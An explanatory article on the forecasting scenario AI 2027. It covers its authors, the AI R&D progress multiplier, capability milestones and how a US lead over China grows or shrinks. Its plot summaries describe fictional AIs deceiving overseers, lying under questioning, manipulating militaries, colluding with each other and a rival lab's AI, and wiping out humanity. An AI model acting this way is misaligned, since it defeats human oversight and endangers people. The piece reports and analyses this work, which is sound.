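# How AI 2027 turns a lead of a few months over China into a large capability gap

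## The scenario, its authors and its central measure

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published *AI 2027* online on 3 April 2025. It is a fictional month-by-month account of how artificial intelligence might develop from mid-2025 to the end of the decade. Rodriguez and Cox, writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, say that millions of people have read it, including US Vice President Vance. In the story, an American company hands its AI research over to AI, a Chinese project follows a few months behind, and before the end of 2027 the American company has a system much better than the best human at every intellectual task. Much of the plot depends on that lead of a few months, which is the main reason the Americans give for continuing when their own model starts to look untrustworthy.

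### Who wrote it, and how

Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, left the governance team at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, in 2024 over concerns that it was acting recklessly, according to The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025). In a rougher scenario from August 2021, he got many things wrong but correctly predicted sweeping controls on AI chip exports and training runs costing $100 million. Eli Lifland ranks first on the all-time leaderboard of a forecasting tournament run by RAND, the American research institute. Thomas Larsen founded the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, and Romeo Dean, then a computer science student at Harvard, handled the forecasts of chips and security. The fifth author, the blogger Scott Alexander, explained in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that he had joined as a part-time volunteer to make the drafts readable.

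Lifland gave some of the history in AXRP's *50* (2026), the fiftieth episode of a podcast on AI risk. He wrote a first draft in early 2024 with a little help from Kokotajlo, and Larsen joined around the middle of that year. The authors wrote the scenario one period at a time, asking what would happen next, until they reached an ending. Then they threw that version away and started again. They also ran about 25 tabletop exercises, war games in which players take the parts of governments, companies and AIs, and collected comments from more than 100 people, including dozens each of specialists in AI governance and in technical work.

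The website carries several supplementary forecasts. For computing power, the authors roughly followed the order of running the model first and then writing its output into the story. The forecasts of when AI would automate coding, and of how fast it would improve afterwards, came late in the project, when changing the story's pace would have meant rewriting most of the text. Lifland said that these supplements influenced the spacing of the main milestones but otherwise mostly explained the authors' reasoning. The story's figures for research speed are therefore judgements published with supporting reasoning, rather than the results of a simulation.

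### How literally to take it

The title has caused some confusion. At publication, 2027 was the authors' modal (single most likely) year for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a human can. Their medians, the years by which they thought AGI had an even chance of arriving, were later because each of them also put considerable probability on much later dates. Kokotajlo's median was 2028 and Lifland's was about 2031.

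Kokotajlo and Lifland have both since moved their forecasts later. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025), a revision of the original model, put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the original had. On Daniel Filan's podcast, in an episode recorded some months before its release in August 2026, Lifland gave Kokotajlo's median for AGI as 2030 and his own as 2035, and added that recent progress might pull both forward a little. Kokotajlo still put about a 20% chance on AGI by the end of 2027.

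A story about a lead over China can work even if the year is wrong, as long as the pace of progress is roughly right. But Lifland thinks the year and the pace are linked. If the automation of coding comes late, that will be a sign that each step in capability is harder than the authors had assumed, and the steps after it will probably be harder too. The later dates are therefore also weak evidence for slower progress, which would make a lead of a few months worth less.

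Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) write in the introduction to the print version of *AI 2027* that "much of this is guesswork." They considered the account up to the end of 2026 much better grounded than the rest, since it mostly extends existing trends. For 2027 they wrote down roughly their median guess at the pace and thought it could plausibly be five times slower or faster. They tried to pick the most likely answer to the big questions, then filled in details they knew to be individually improbable. Lifland, for example, put the probability of the particular goals that the AIs develop in the story at perhaps 10 or 20%.

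The authors recommend neither ending. They wrote the bleak one first, because it seemed to them the most plausible continuation, and then looked for the most likely route from the same starting point to a future in which humans stay in control. They think slowing down is the better of the two choices. They published their recommendations in July 2026 in a sequel, *AI 2040: Plan A*. It calls for a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported, and would spread the final stage of AI development over about a decade.

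### The companies, the models and the two endings

In AI 2027, the leading American AI company is OpenBrain, which the authors invented to avoid singling out a real company. At the start of the story, its competitors are three to nine months behind.

DeepCent is the leading Chinese AI company, a stand-in for DeepSeek, Tencent, Alibaba and others. It later becomes the core of a state-led project that pools China's best researchers and most of its chips.

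The Agent series at OpenBrain starts with Agent-1, a knowledgeable but scatterbrained assistant. Agent-2 follows, then Agent-3, which takes over the coding, and Agent-4, which does AI research better than any human. Agent-5 appears only in the ending where nobody stops Agent-4. Agent-4 designs it to serve Agent-4's own goals.

In the race ending, a committee of executives and officials votes in October 2027 to keep using Agent-4, despite signs that it is working against them. The American and Chinese AIs eventually strike a sham peace deal that serves neither country, and in 2030 their joint successor wipes out humanity.

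In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and goes back to weaker models whose reasoning people can read. It loses its lead, then regains it when the US government gives it the computing power of its American rivals. Its later systems do what their overseers want and are strong enough to bargain with a Chinese AI that has its own goals. This leaves a small committee with enormous power, which the AI Futures Project depicts it using mostly well.

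### Compute, algorithms and weights

The authors divide AI progress into two parts that contribute about equally. One is compute, the computing power that a company uses to train and run its models and to test researchers' ideas in experiments. Using more compute generally produces a better model but costs more. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train. The datacenters that OpenBrain is building in late 2025 could train a model with 10²⁸ operations, 500 times as many.

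The other part is algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that produce either an existing ability with less compute or a new ability with the same compute. The authors also count changes of approach, such as the move from game-playing programs to large language models.

An AI that does research mainly speeds up the algorithmic half. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), the supplement on what happens after AI automates coding, notes that a company can use a better algorithm almost at once, while a better chip design takes a long time to reach mass production.

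Training produces a file of model weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, and anyone who has the file can run the model. In AI 2027, OpenBrain's weights take up a few terabytes, which a well-prepared spy agency could steal over a network in a couple of hours. Algorithmic secrets are even easier to steal, because one person can explain many of them to another in conversation. Datacenters can't be stolen in these ways, so a follower may catch up in methods, or even in models, and still be badly short of compute.

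### The progress multiplier

AI 2027 uses an "AI R&D progress multiplier" to measure how much AI speeds up research. The multiplier is how many times faster a lab's algorithms improve with AI help than they would with human researchers alone. In the scenario, OpenBrain's multiplier is 1.5 in early 2026, so one week of work with AI yields as much algorithmic progress as 1.5 weeks without it.

Kokotajlo and Lifland define the multiplier with a thought experiment. They compare the leading AI project with an imaginary copy that may not use any AI newer than 2024 to speed up its research. Neither project may add much compute. If the copy needs N weeks to match one week of the real project's progress, the multiplier is N.

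The multiplier covers only algorithms, so it overstates how much faster AI as a whole is improving. If algorithms supply half of normal progress and compute keeps growing at its usual rate, a multiplier of m speeds up overall progress by a factor of about (m + 1)/2. That factor is 1.25 for a multiplier of 1.5 and 5.5 for a multiplier of 10, which the authors round to about 5.

The measure includes the time that experiments take, which is why the story's multipliers are much smaller than its workforces would suggest. Agent-3 gives OpenBrain the equivalent of 50,000 copies of the best human coder, each working at thirty times human speed, but the multiplier is only about 4 because the coders all have to wait for test runs on the same chips.

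The multiplier is relative. It compares a lab's rate of progress with what the same lab would achieve at that moment without AI help. It does not account for discoveries getting harder as the easy ones run out, so a multiplier of 100 does not necessarily mean a century of progress every year. AI 2027 gives the example of human researchers who have been halving the cost of training a GPT-4-class model every year when the multiplier suddenly jumps to 100. The cost now halves every 3.65 days. But if humans would have reached a limit after five to ten more years of work, the AIs reach the same limit after 18 to 37 days.

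For the same reason, multipliers from different dates cannot be compared directly as measures of speed. On AXRP, Lifland imagined an AI with a multiplier of a million in a world where algorithms are already close to perfect. It would achieve almost nothing there, but an enormous amount in the present. He admitted that the group's first timelines model had wrongly treated a doubling of the multiplier as a doubling of actual progress, which made its forecast for the automation of coding too early.

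Kokotajlo and Lifland calculate every company's multiplier against the same baseline, which is OpenBrain's projected human staff and compute without AI help. If they used each firm's own staff instead, a firm could raise its multiplier by firing the people its AI had made redundant. They call the shared baseline the least bad solution they have found. Two labs that run the same AI have the same multiplier by definition, even though the one with fewer chips moves more slowly, so the multiplier does not measure OpenBrain's speed relative to DeepCent's. A lab that steals the leader's model weights can therefore gain most of the leader's multiplier without matching its speed.

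### The four milestones

AI 2027 uses four milestones to mark progress from automated coding to superintelligence. In the race ending, all four fall between March and December 2027. The definitions below are shortened versions of Kokotajlo and Lifland's.

| Milestone | What the AI does | Where the authors set the bar |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | The coding in AI research, as well as the best human coder, but faster and in many copies | With 5% of its compute, the company can run 30 AI agents per human researcher, each finishing coding tasks 30 times faster than its top coder |
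| Superhuman AI researcher | The whole job of the best human AI researcher, but faster and in many copies | The same speed and numbers, for every research task |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | AI research, vastly better than the best human | Its lead in skill over the company's best researcher is twice that researcher's lead over the median one |
| Artificial superintelligence | Every cognitive task, much better than the best human | In each field, its lead over the best professional is twice that professional's lead over the median one |

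A superhuman coder can build and run any experiment but may still need people to tell it which experiments are worth running. A superhuman AI researcher also has that judgement, which the authors call research taste. They expect AI to master coding first because examples of code are plentiful and a computer can check whether a program works, while nobody can quickly grade a research idea.

The "twice" in the definition of a superintelligent AI researcher refers to ratios. If the best researcher's work is worth k times the median researcher's, the AI's work is worth k² times the best researcher's, before counting its speed and its many copies. If k is 3, the AI's work is worth nine times the best researcher's.

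People usually describe a lead in AI as a lag, meaning how many months ago the leader was where the follower is now. A capability gap is how much better the leader's AI is than the follower's today. AI 2027 predicts that a given lag will produce a far larger capability gap once AI has automated AI research. In its summary of the scenario, the AI Futures Project writes that a few months will then amount to "a huge capabilities gap". That passage is about how far the public trails what companies have in-house, but the reasoning also applies to a foreign rival. Lifland said of competing AI companies that two months during a fast takeoff is "a very wide range". In the scenario, DeepCent is about six months behind in mid-2026 and two months behind in autumn 2027.

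## Where the gap widens and where it closes in the story

DeepCent gains ground on OpenBrain only twice in AI 2027. In February 2027 it steals OpenBrain's best model, and in the slowdown ending it catches up because OpenBrain stops using its best model. Neither gain comes from doing research faster. The rest of the time, DeepCent's lag holds steady or grows, because OpenBrain has better AIs to do its research and more chips to run them on.

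The table lists the AI Futures Project's figures from the story and its notes. The compute shares are percentages of the world's AI computing power, and the Chinese shares cover the whole country. An empty cell means the scenario has no figure for that date.

| Date | DeepCent's lag | OpenBrain's multiplier | DeepCent's multiplier | OpenBrain's compute share | China's compute share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
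| Early 2026 | | 1.5 | | | |
| Mid-2026 | About 6 months | | | | 12% |
| January 2027 | | 3 | | | |
| March 2027 | | 4 | | | |
| June 2027 | | 10 | | | |
| August 2027 | 2 months | 25 | 10 | 20% | 10% |
| September 2027 | 2 months | 50 | | | |
| October 2027 | 2 months | 70, cut to 20 in the slowdown ending | | | |
| November 2027, race ending | 3 months | | | | |
| November 2027, slowdown ending | | | | 50% | |
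| December 2027, slowdown ending | None | | | | |
| February 2028, slowdown ending | | 200 | 150 | | |

AI 2027 gives DeepCent's multiplier only twice, so for most of the story the only measure of DeepCent's progress is its lag in months.

### Six months behind in 2026

By late 2025 OpenBrain has spent $100 billion on a network of datacenters with as much computing power as 2.5 million Nvidia H100s, a leading AI chip of 2024. It uses its new model, Agent-1, mainly to speed up its own research, and by early 2026 its algorithms are improving faster than its competitors'. Several rival models, including an open-weight one that anyone can download, now match OpenBrain's older public model, Agent-0. OpenBrain responds by releasing Agent-1.

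China has much less compute. In mid-2026 it holds about 3 million H100-equivalents (each the compute of one Nvidia H100 chip), twice as many as a year earlier. The AI Futures Project estimates that Chinese-made Huawei chips account for about 800,000 of the increase, smuggled Nvidia chips for 450,000 and legal imports for 250,000. That keeps China at about 12% of the world's AI compute. Its domestic chips are also about three years behind the best ones from Taiwan, and engineers find the older technology harder to work with.

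At this point DeepCent is about six months behind OpenBrain's best models. For comparison, AI 2027 cites DeepSeek's release of R1 in January 2025, a month after OpenAI released o1, which was about as good. AI 2027 argues that the true gap was wider, because OpenAI had worked on o1 for a long time and probably had something comparable to R1 a few months before o1 came out.

China is also falling further behind on algorithms, because its weaker models help less with research. This is the first sign of the feedback loop that drives the rest of the plot, in which the lab with the better AI improves its AI faster.

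China's leader responds by pooling the country's AI effort. The companies start by sharing ideas, and by the end of 2026 they are sharing model weights and dividing tasks among their datacenters. The group that DeepCent leads already uses almost half of China's AI compute. More than 80% of new chips go to the Centralized Development Zone, a guarded site at the Tianwan nuclear power plant. It has enough electricity for the largest single cluster of chips in the world, but China needs at least another year to get the chips to fill it.

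Pooling helps DeepCent more than the extra chips do. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, the scenario's supplement on computing power, estimated that China used about 14% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2024. Only a fifth of that, or 3% of the world total, was used for AGI work, while OpenAI had about 5%. Dean projected that by the end of 2027 the leading company would have 20% and China still about 12%. If China kept giving a fifth of its compute to AGI, that work would have about an eighth of the leading company's compute. By putting nearly all its compute into one project, China keeps the leading company's advantage to roughly two to one. Dean described these estimates as informed but uncertain.

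Meanwhile, China's intelligence agencies are planning to steal OpenBrain's weights. They expect to succeed only once, because OpenBrain will notice and improve its security. Stealing Agent-1 immediately would raise China's research speed by nearly 50%, but they decide to wait for a better model, even though OpenBrain may secure it first.

### The theft of Agent-2

In January 2027 OpenBrain has Agent-2, which triples the speed of its algorithmic progress, compared with the doubling it got from the latest version of Agent-1. OpenBrain keeps the new model in-house and tells only a small circle of staff and officials what it can do, but Chinese spies have been inside the company for years, and in February China steals Agent-2's weights.

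DeepCent now has OpenBrain's best model, so its multiplier should rise to about 3, the same as OpenBrain's, once the model is running well. That takes a few weeks because DeepCent uses many kinds of chips that are hard to connect efficiently, and its training software is slower and fails more often than the American equivalent. Fixing these problems mostly takes effort and testing, which suits Agent-2. Within a month or so, the Chinese datacenters run almost as efficiently as the American ones.

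The theft does not ease DeepCent's shortage of chips. In February OpenBrain has about twice as much compute as DeepCent, and the other American companies together have about five times as much as DeepCent.

Russia also tries and fails to steal Agent-2. Its spies regularly take algorithmic secrets from American companies, but the AI Futures Project notes that these are not very useful to a country with no notable AGI project. China can use what it steals because it already has the researchers and datacenters.

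The US President retaliates with cyberattacks on DeepCent, but they do no serious damage. By then 40% of China's AI compute is in the Centralized Development Zone, and DeepCent has cut the site off from outside networks. OpenBrain also closes many of its own high-speed connections. By May, another such theft would take more than three months, but one spy at OpenBrain is still passing algorithmic secrets to Beijing.

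### OpenBrain leaves its American rivals behind

OpenBrain moves past the stolen model almost at once. Thousands of copies of Agent-2 help it develop two new methods. One lets a model reason and remember in its own internal code, which can hold far more information than written words. The other trains a model to quickly reach answers that previously took it a long time and a lot of computation. These methods lead to Agent-3 in March, and the multiplier rises to 4.

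OpenBrain's AI R&D progress multiplier then rises to 10 in June, 25 in August and 50 in September. Once AI does all the coding, OpenBrain can quickly build training exercises for the skills that Agent-3 still lacks, such as research taste. In one exercise, about a thousand copies of the model get a few hundred chips and a set of research problems, and they are scored on how impressive their results are. By June the company is making about a year of algorithmic progress every month, and most of its human researchers can't contribute anything useful. When they suggest an idea, the AIs often reply that they tested it three weeks ago and found it unpromising.

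In July the other American companies release AIs nearly as good as the automated coder OpenBrain had in January, which puts them at least six months behind. Their lag has not changed much since late 2025, when it was three to nine months, but OpenBrain's AIs have improved so quickly that the other companies can no longer compete. They press the government for immediate regulation to slow OpenBrain down. The President sides with OpenBrain, which then releases Agent-3-mini, a cheaper and weaker version of Agent-3 that is still far better than the other companies' models.

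A month later DeepCent is only two months behind, closer to OpenBrain than any of its American rivals, though it has no more chips than they do. Dean expected the largest two or three AI companies each to have 15 to 20% of the world's compute by the end of 2027, which is more than all of China has. Ideas probably leak to the American rivals too, since OpenBrain's employees share houses and go to parties with people who work at those companies, but only DeepCent has had Agent-2's weights.

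### August to October 2027

By August, DeepCent is using Agent-2 and has trained it further. Its AIs give it a multiplier of 10, compared with OpenBrain's 25. OpenBrain reached 10 in June, which is consistent with the stated lag of two months.

The lag was probably shorter in the spring, because DeepCent had the same model as OpenBrain for a few weeks after the theft. It has since fallen behind again. The AI Futures Project puts DeepCent's pace at half of OpenBrain's, mainly because it has fewer chips. Half looks a little generous, since DeepCent's multiplier of 10 is only two-fifths of OpenBrain's 25, and the multipliers don't account for the difference in chips.

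China's stock of chips has nearly tripled since mid-2026, to about 8 million H100-equivalents, but the rest of the world has been buying chips faster, so China's share of the total has slipped to 10%. OpenBrain has 20%, and all the American companies together have 70%. The story treats the whole Chinese share as DeepCent's, but a note implies that DeepCent uses about three-quarters of it, which would give OpenBrain about 2.7 times DeepCent's compute rather than twice. China's one advantage is that almost all its usable compute goes to a single project, while the Americans divide theirs among competing companies.

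Two American measures in August make it harder for DeepCent to catch up. The White House tightens restrictions on chip exports and orders wiretaps of OpenBrain's employees, which expose the last Chinese spy. By then China has learned the design of Agent-3 and the plans for Agent-4, but afterward it has to train its own models. AI 2027 predicts that the lag will lengthen.

Both governments consider changing the balance by force. American officials draw up a plan to seize the datacenters of the trailing American companies and give them to OpenBrain, and they ask the Pentagon for a plan to attack Chinese datacenters. Some Chinese officials want to try another theft, perhaps by breaking into a datacenter. Others want to move against Taiwan, where TSMC makes more than 80% of America's AI chips. China also approaches American diplomats about an arms control treaty, but without success, as Washington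 would rather increase its lead.

In September, OpenBrain has Agent-4 and makes a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week. DeepCent is still two months behind, but OpenBrain now makes much more progress in two months than it did in six months in 2026.

China's short lag becomes an argument against caution. When OpenBrain's safety team finds signs that Agent-4 is working against the company, it asks to suspend the model and investigate. The company's leaders are interested, but the evidence is circumstantial and a pause could give China the lead. In October, the Oversight Committee of executives and officials hears the same argument. Those who want to continue say a slowdown would sacrifice America's lead unless the government sabotages the Chinese project, probably with military strikes, or negotiates a last-minute treaty. Neither seems likely. The committee votes six to four in both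 endings, to continue in the race ending and to slow down in the other.

### The race ending: three months ahead

In the race ending, 300,000 copies of Agent-4 keep working at sixty times human speed, and by November they have produced Agent-5. DeepCent is now three months behind. AI 2027 gives no separate reason for the extra month, but it fits the prediction in the August chapter. OpenBrain's research is still accelerating, while DeepCent has fewer chips and nothing left to copy.

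China's leader then offers large concessions for a treaty pausing AI development. He understands that a sufficiently advanced American AI could bring down his government, and Chinese safety researchers have convinced him that the AIs themselves may be dangerous. Most of the American public wants to negotiate. OpenBrain's leaders ask the President, "Why stop when we are winning?" He agrees, and the race continues.

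The Oversight Committee expects to turn the lead into a decisive victory, but it never does. Agent-5 offers to help the military with weapons research and cyberattacks that China could not trace, and the committee gives it more freedom to act.

After November, the story gives no more figures for the lag. In early 2028 China has DeepCent-2, which is mildly superhuman. By mid-2028 Agent-5 is far beyond the best humans in every field. DeepCent-2 recognises what Agent-5 is doing because it would do the same in Agent-5's position. The two want different things, but they agree to support each other against the humans.

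Each AI then persuades its country's military that the other side is building terrifying weapons. By 2029 both countries have enormous robot arsenals, and they accept a sham peace treaty proposed by the AIs. Under the treaty, a jointly designed successor called Consensus-1 replaces both AIs and secretly serves their goals.

Agent-5 accepts a compromise although it started well ahead. The AI Futures Project explains that the AIs wanted to avoid fighting each other, but it doesn't say how they divide the gains. The size of the lead makes little difference to the people of either country in this ending, because neither government controls its own AI.

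### The slowdown ending: the lead disappears

In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain first cuts the link that lets copies of Agent-4 share memories. Investigators then question isolated copies and catch them telling contradictory lies, and the company shuts the model down. Its replacement, Safer-1, reuses Agent-2's early training but has to reason in readable English. Safer-1 is still untrustworthy, but its overseers can see when it is plotting.

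Research is slower with Safer-1, which has a speed multiplier of barely 20, compared with 70 for Agent-4. OpenBrain spends October building a model less capable than the one it had in September, while DeepCent keeps advancing. By December, the two companies' AIs are about equally capable.

OpenBrain's next model, Safer-2, appears in January 2028 and roughly matches what Agent-4 could do in October. The change of course has therefore set OpenBrain back about three months, more than its two-month lead.

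DeepCent suspects that its own model, DeepCent-1, has the same problem as Agent-4. The company thinks it can't slow down without falling further behind, so it looks for a safety method that is quick to apply and barely reduces performance. Hundreds of experts in both countries claim to have one. DeepCent has less expertise in the subject than OpenBrain had in August, and it picks a method that seems convincing to everyone in the room. By the summer of 2028, DeepCent-1's successor, DeepCent-2, is secretly pursuing its own goals.

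### How OpenBrain regains the lead

In November the President uses the Defense Production Act, a law that gives the US government powers over private industry for national defence. He closes the AGI projects of OpenBrain's five leading American competitors and has most of their compute sold to OpenBrain. The companies' leaders cooperate because they get a place in the combined project. The sale raises OpenBrain's share of world compute from 20% to 50%. The remaining US compute, another 20% of the world total, stays where it is because it is either scattered among small sites or needed for essential work.

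This gives OpenBrain about five times as much compute as DeepCent without any new chips. The AI Futures Project argues that compute matters more than it used to. Brilliant human researchers could once make up for a shortage of chips, as DeepSeek's did with its V3 model. By December 2027, AIs of about equal ability do all the research in both countries, so the side that can run more copies and experiments should pull ahead.

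Sabotage also widens the gap. In December, American cyberattacks and DeepCent's precautions against them slow the Chinese project by about 25%. DeepCent must, for example, check its training data many times for tampering. Chinese attacks also slow OpenBrain, but by less. As OpenBrain's AIs improve, it can assign hundreds of thousands of them to finding ways to disrupt the Centralized Development Zone. The best targets are outside the zone's defences, such as chip deliveries, the power supply and the zone's few workers. By February the attacks are slowing the Chinese project by 40%.

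China can see that it is about to fall behind for good. It wants both countries to slow down and considers going to war if the United States refuses. Diplomats discuss a complete pause, a joint research project and an international inspectorate. Engineers think they could verify an agreement, but neither government trusts the technology enough or wants to be seen giving in. The talks produce no agreement, and the United States tightens export controls again and requires every chip to carry tamper-resistant control features, including location tracking.

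OpenBrain is ahead again by February 2028. Its new model, Safer-3, has a multiplier of 200, compared with 150 for DeepCent-1. This lead is proportionally smaller than in August 2027, when the multipliers were 25 and 10 and OpenBrain had only about twice DeepCent's compute. Five times the compute and a sabotage campaign have so far produced a modest lead, but they have had only about two months to take effect since the two sides were level.

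Safer-3 sets out three choices for the President. The United States can hold its AIs back and let China overtake it, race until it can defeat China, or make a deal. He chooses to race. In April OpenBrain builds Safer-4, which is far better than the best humans in every field. Some of the staff beg for more time to check that it is safe, but DeepCent is close behind, so OpenBrain goes ahead, as it did in the race ending.

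In July DeepCent-2 secretly contacts Safer-4 and offers to betray China. The American lead does affect the terms of this deal, because Safer-4 and its American overseers are stronger and so get most of the resources in space, while DeepCent-2 gets the rest. The AIs also write a public treaty that gives both governments almost everything they want, and Consensus-1 will enforce the treaty and the secret deal together. Safer-4 tells the White House about both agreements, but DeepCent-2 tells China only about the treaty. In 2030 pro-democracy protests break out in China. The government's AIs sabotage its attempts to suppress them, and the Communist Party loses power in a bloodless coup.

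## How the authors estimated the speed-up from AI researchers

In the race ending, OpenBrain takes nine months to get from an AI that does all its coding to artificial superintelligence. Kokotajlo and Lifland defend that pace in *Takeoff Forecast* by estimating how much research separates each milestone from the next, and then how much AI would speed up that research.

### Human years, divided by a rising multiplier

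Kokotajlo and Lifland first estimate how many years OpenBrain's staff would take to get from each milestone to the next if its AIs did no research. In this scenario, the staff can study and improve a superhuman coder, but it can't help them. The company hires nobody, buys no chips and never trains a model with more computation than it took to train the superhuman coder, so all progress has to come from better software.

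They then divide those years by the progress multiplier. Lifland gave an example on AXRP in which three years of human work, done five times as fast, takes three-fifths of a year. Dividing works because the multiplier compares humans and AIs at the same stage of research, when the same easy discoveries have already been made.

The multiplier also goes up as the AIs improve. The simulation raises it exponentially from its value at one milestone to its value at the next. If the human-only time is T years and the multiplier rises from m to M, the calendar time is

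T × (1/m − 1/M) ÷ ln(M/m).

Four years of human work therefore takes about five months if the multiplier rises from 5 to 25, compared with almost ten months if it stays at 5.

The table gives the main figures, with 80% intervals in brackets. Each interval leaves a 10% chance of a lower value and a 10% chance of a higher one.

| Milestone | Multiplier | Human-only years to the next milestone | Forecast date | Date in the race ending |
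|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5 | 15% chance of 0, otherwise 4 (1.5 to 10) | March 2027 (assumed) | March 2027 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 25 | 19 (2.3 to 380) | July 2027 (March 2027 to March 2028) | August 2027 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250 | 95 (2.4 to 1,000,000) | November 2027 (May 2027 to 2034) | November 2027 |
| Artificial superintelligence | 2,000 | | April 2028 (June 2027 to after 2100) | December 2027 |

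The forecast takes its starting date from the story. In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) gave 2030 and 2028 as their own median dates for the superhuman coder, though they considered 2027 one of the most likely years. They later found a programming error that had made their model's date about nine months too early.

### Four years to a superhuman AI researcher

To estimate the first human-only time, Kokotajlo and Lifland asked what a superhuman coder might still lack. They gave a 15% chance that it would lack nothing important, because people are bad at guessing which skills will be hard for machines, and an AI trained to be a great engineer might also be a great scientist.

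The authors gave a 55% chance that the coder would lack skills that its training had not covered. Engineers would then have to create new training tasks, such as managing a research team or predicting an experiment's result before it runs. The authors guessed that this would take about two years if the new training needed no more compute than the coder's had, and about five years if it needed much more, because algorithms would first have to become more efficient.

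The other 30% is for a scientific obstacle. Research ideas are so much harder to grade than code that AI might need a new way of learning. Kokotajlo and Lifland again guessed that solving this problem would take about five years, rather than decades, because AI researchers had overcome many similar barriers in the previous ten years.

Together these cases give a median of about four years when the answer isn't zero. The cases make the reasoning easier to follow, but their probabilities and durations are guesses.

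### Why much faster coding gives a multiplier of only 5

Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that a superhuman coder's speed and the number of copies running make coding as a whole about 100 times faster. But somebody still has to choose the experiments, wait for them to run and interpret the results. Once coding is almost instant, those jobs take up nearly all the time.

To estimate their multiplier, the authors listed the ways a company could use cheap, fast coding to get more out of its chips, and guessed a range for each. They didn't subtract coding time from a normal research project.

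| Change | Effect on research speed |
|---|---|
| Concentrating chips on the most valuable project | 1.5 to 3 times |
| Running smaller experiments where possible | 1.2 to 2 times |
| Wasting less compute on bugs and failed runs | 1.2 to 2 times |
| Testing more in each experiment | 1.1 to 1.5 times |
| Blind spots shared by identical copies | 0.8 to 1 times |

The largest gain comes from concentrating a company's chips on one project at a time. A company might give its best team 20% of its chips. Giving that team all of them would make it only about 1.5 times faster, because many of the chips would sit idle while people wrote the next experiment. If AI researchers have the code ready almost at once, the team can use all the chips and go about five times faster. The company can then finish its most valuable project before moving on to the next.

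Multiplying the ranges together gives 5.8, with a 90% range of 3.4 to 10. Kokotajlo and Lifland settled on 5. They thought a superhuman coder would also help a little with choosing experiments, which would raise the estimate, but extending the same method to the next milestone gave a result they didn't believe.

### How surveys produced the figure of 25

For a superhuman AI researcher, multiplying the gains from each improvement gives a speed-up of 417 times. The authors rejected this estimate because it felt too high. Two other methods gave 26 and 24, so they chose 25.

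The calculation that gives 26 starts with OpenBrain's existing staff working 30 times faster. Each person then has a thirtieth as much compute for every hour of their own working time. In an informal poll of six AI safety researchers, the median answer was that a tenfold cut in compute would reduce their speed to 60% of normal. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 40%, since research at the leading companies probably depends more on compute. They then estimated that a thirtyfold cut would reduce speed to 22% of normal, which makes the overall speed-up about 7 times (30 × 22%).

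That adjustment matters because the poll's original 60% would have given about 14. The authors also made a small arithmetic error. Their formula gives 26% rather than 22%, which would make the result nearly 8.

The next change is to have 30 times as many researchers. Extra people can't make an experiment run faster, but they can plan it better, stop it early and analyse it more thoroughly. The authors guessed that this would triple the speed of progress.

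The authors then estimated the speed-up from making every researcher as good as the company's best. They surveyed eight friends who were current or former employees of OpenAI or Google DeepMind. The median answer was that a company staffed entirely by people as good as its best researcher would progress 6.25 times faster than one staffed by people as good as its median researcher. Because a real company already has some excellent people, they used the square root of that figure, 2.5.

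Finally, they reduce the total because copies of one AI would share its blind spots. They "wildly guess" that this multiplies progress by about 0.25 to 0.95. The resulting speed-up is 26, with a 90% range of 8 to 139. Lifland wanted to raise the initial 7 to about 10 because AIs don't sleep, but Kokotajlo preferred to keep it at 7.

The figure of 24 comes from interviews in Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025). The interviewers asked five current or former employees of leading AI companies to imagine that their company had 30 AI copies of every employee, each thinking 30 times faster than a human. Their estimates for AI progress as a whole ranged from about 2 to 20 times the normal pace. Kokotajlo and Lifland took 5 as the typical answer, doubled it because algorithms account for only about half of progress, and multiplied by 2.5 to bring everyone up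 to the level of the best researcher.

The two results agree closely, but they aren't independent. Both include the factor of 2.5 from the survey of eight friends, and without it each would be about 10. Forethought found its interviewees through its researchers' professional networks, and considered them most representative of people who expect fairly rapid progress.

The interviews also suggest why the first method gave 417. When the five researchers estimated each source of improvement separately, the product of their answers was typically 14, almost three times their direct estimate. Multiplying several factors turns small overestimates into a large one. Kokotajlo and Lifland also multiplied factors to get the figure of 5 for the superhuman coder, and they had no survey to check it against.

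### Why higher multipliers depend on research taste

Most of Forethought's interviewees thought the time and compute needed for experiments would be the main limit on progress. Kokotajlo and Lifland agree that this limit is important. They think faster coding soon stops helping much, and that further gains have to come from better research taste, which lets a company learn more from each experiment.

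Kokotajlo and Lifland argue that the slowest part of research need not set a fixed limit on its speed. In their example, carrying out experiments takes half of researchers' time, and AI does nothing to shorten it. A simple calculation would limit the overall speed-up to a factor of two, but the company can make more than twice as much progress if an AI chooses much more valuable experiments, even if they run no faster.

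In the authors' survey, research taste alone accounted for a 3.25-fold difference between a company of median researchers and a company of the best ones. The authors see no sign that the best researchers are close to a limit, and they note that AI companies pay them extremely well. They think an AI at the limits of intelligence could be at least 1,000 times better than the best humans at choosing experiments.

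Kokotajlo and Lifland suggest picturing what might lie just above the human range by imagining a thousand or a million Earths. By chance, one of them might produce somebody with ten times the research taste of today's best researcher. AI designs can also vary in ways that human brains can't. Kokotajlo and Lifland call this reasoning highly speculative, and compare themselves to a caveman who wades into the sea and wonders how deep it gets miles from shore.

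Forethought's interviewees disagreed about how much choosing better experiments could help. One thought that many people were already very good at choosing them and that random noise in the results limited how much better anyone could get. Another thought that a few experiments were worth far more than the rest, so better choices could help a great deal. If the first researcher is right, the multiplier might never rise far above 25.

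### From 25 to 250 and 2,000

Kokotajlo and Lifland treat the jump from the median researcher to the best as a factor of 3.25. A superintelligent AI researcher is two such jumps above the best human, a combined factor of a little over 10, which raises the multiplier from 25 to 250.

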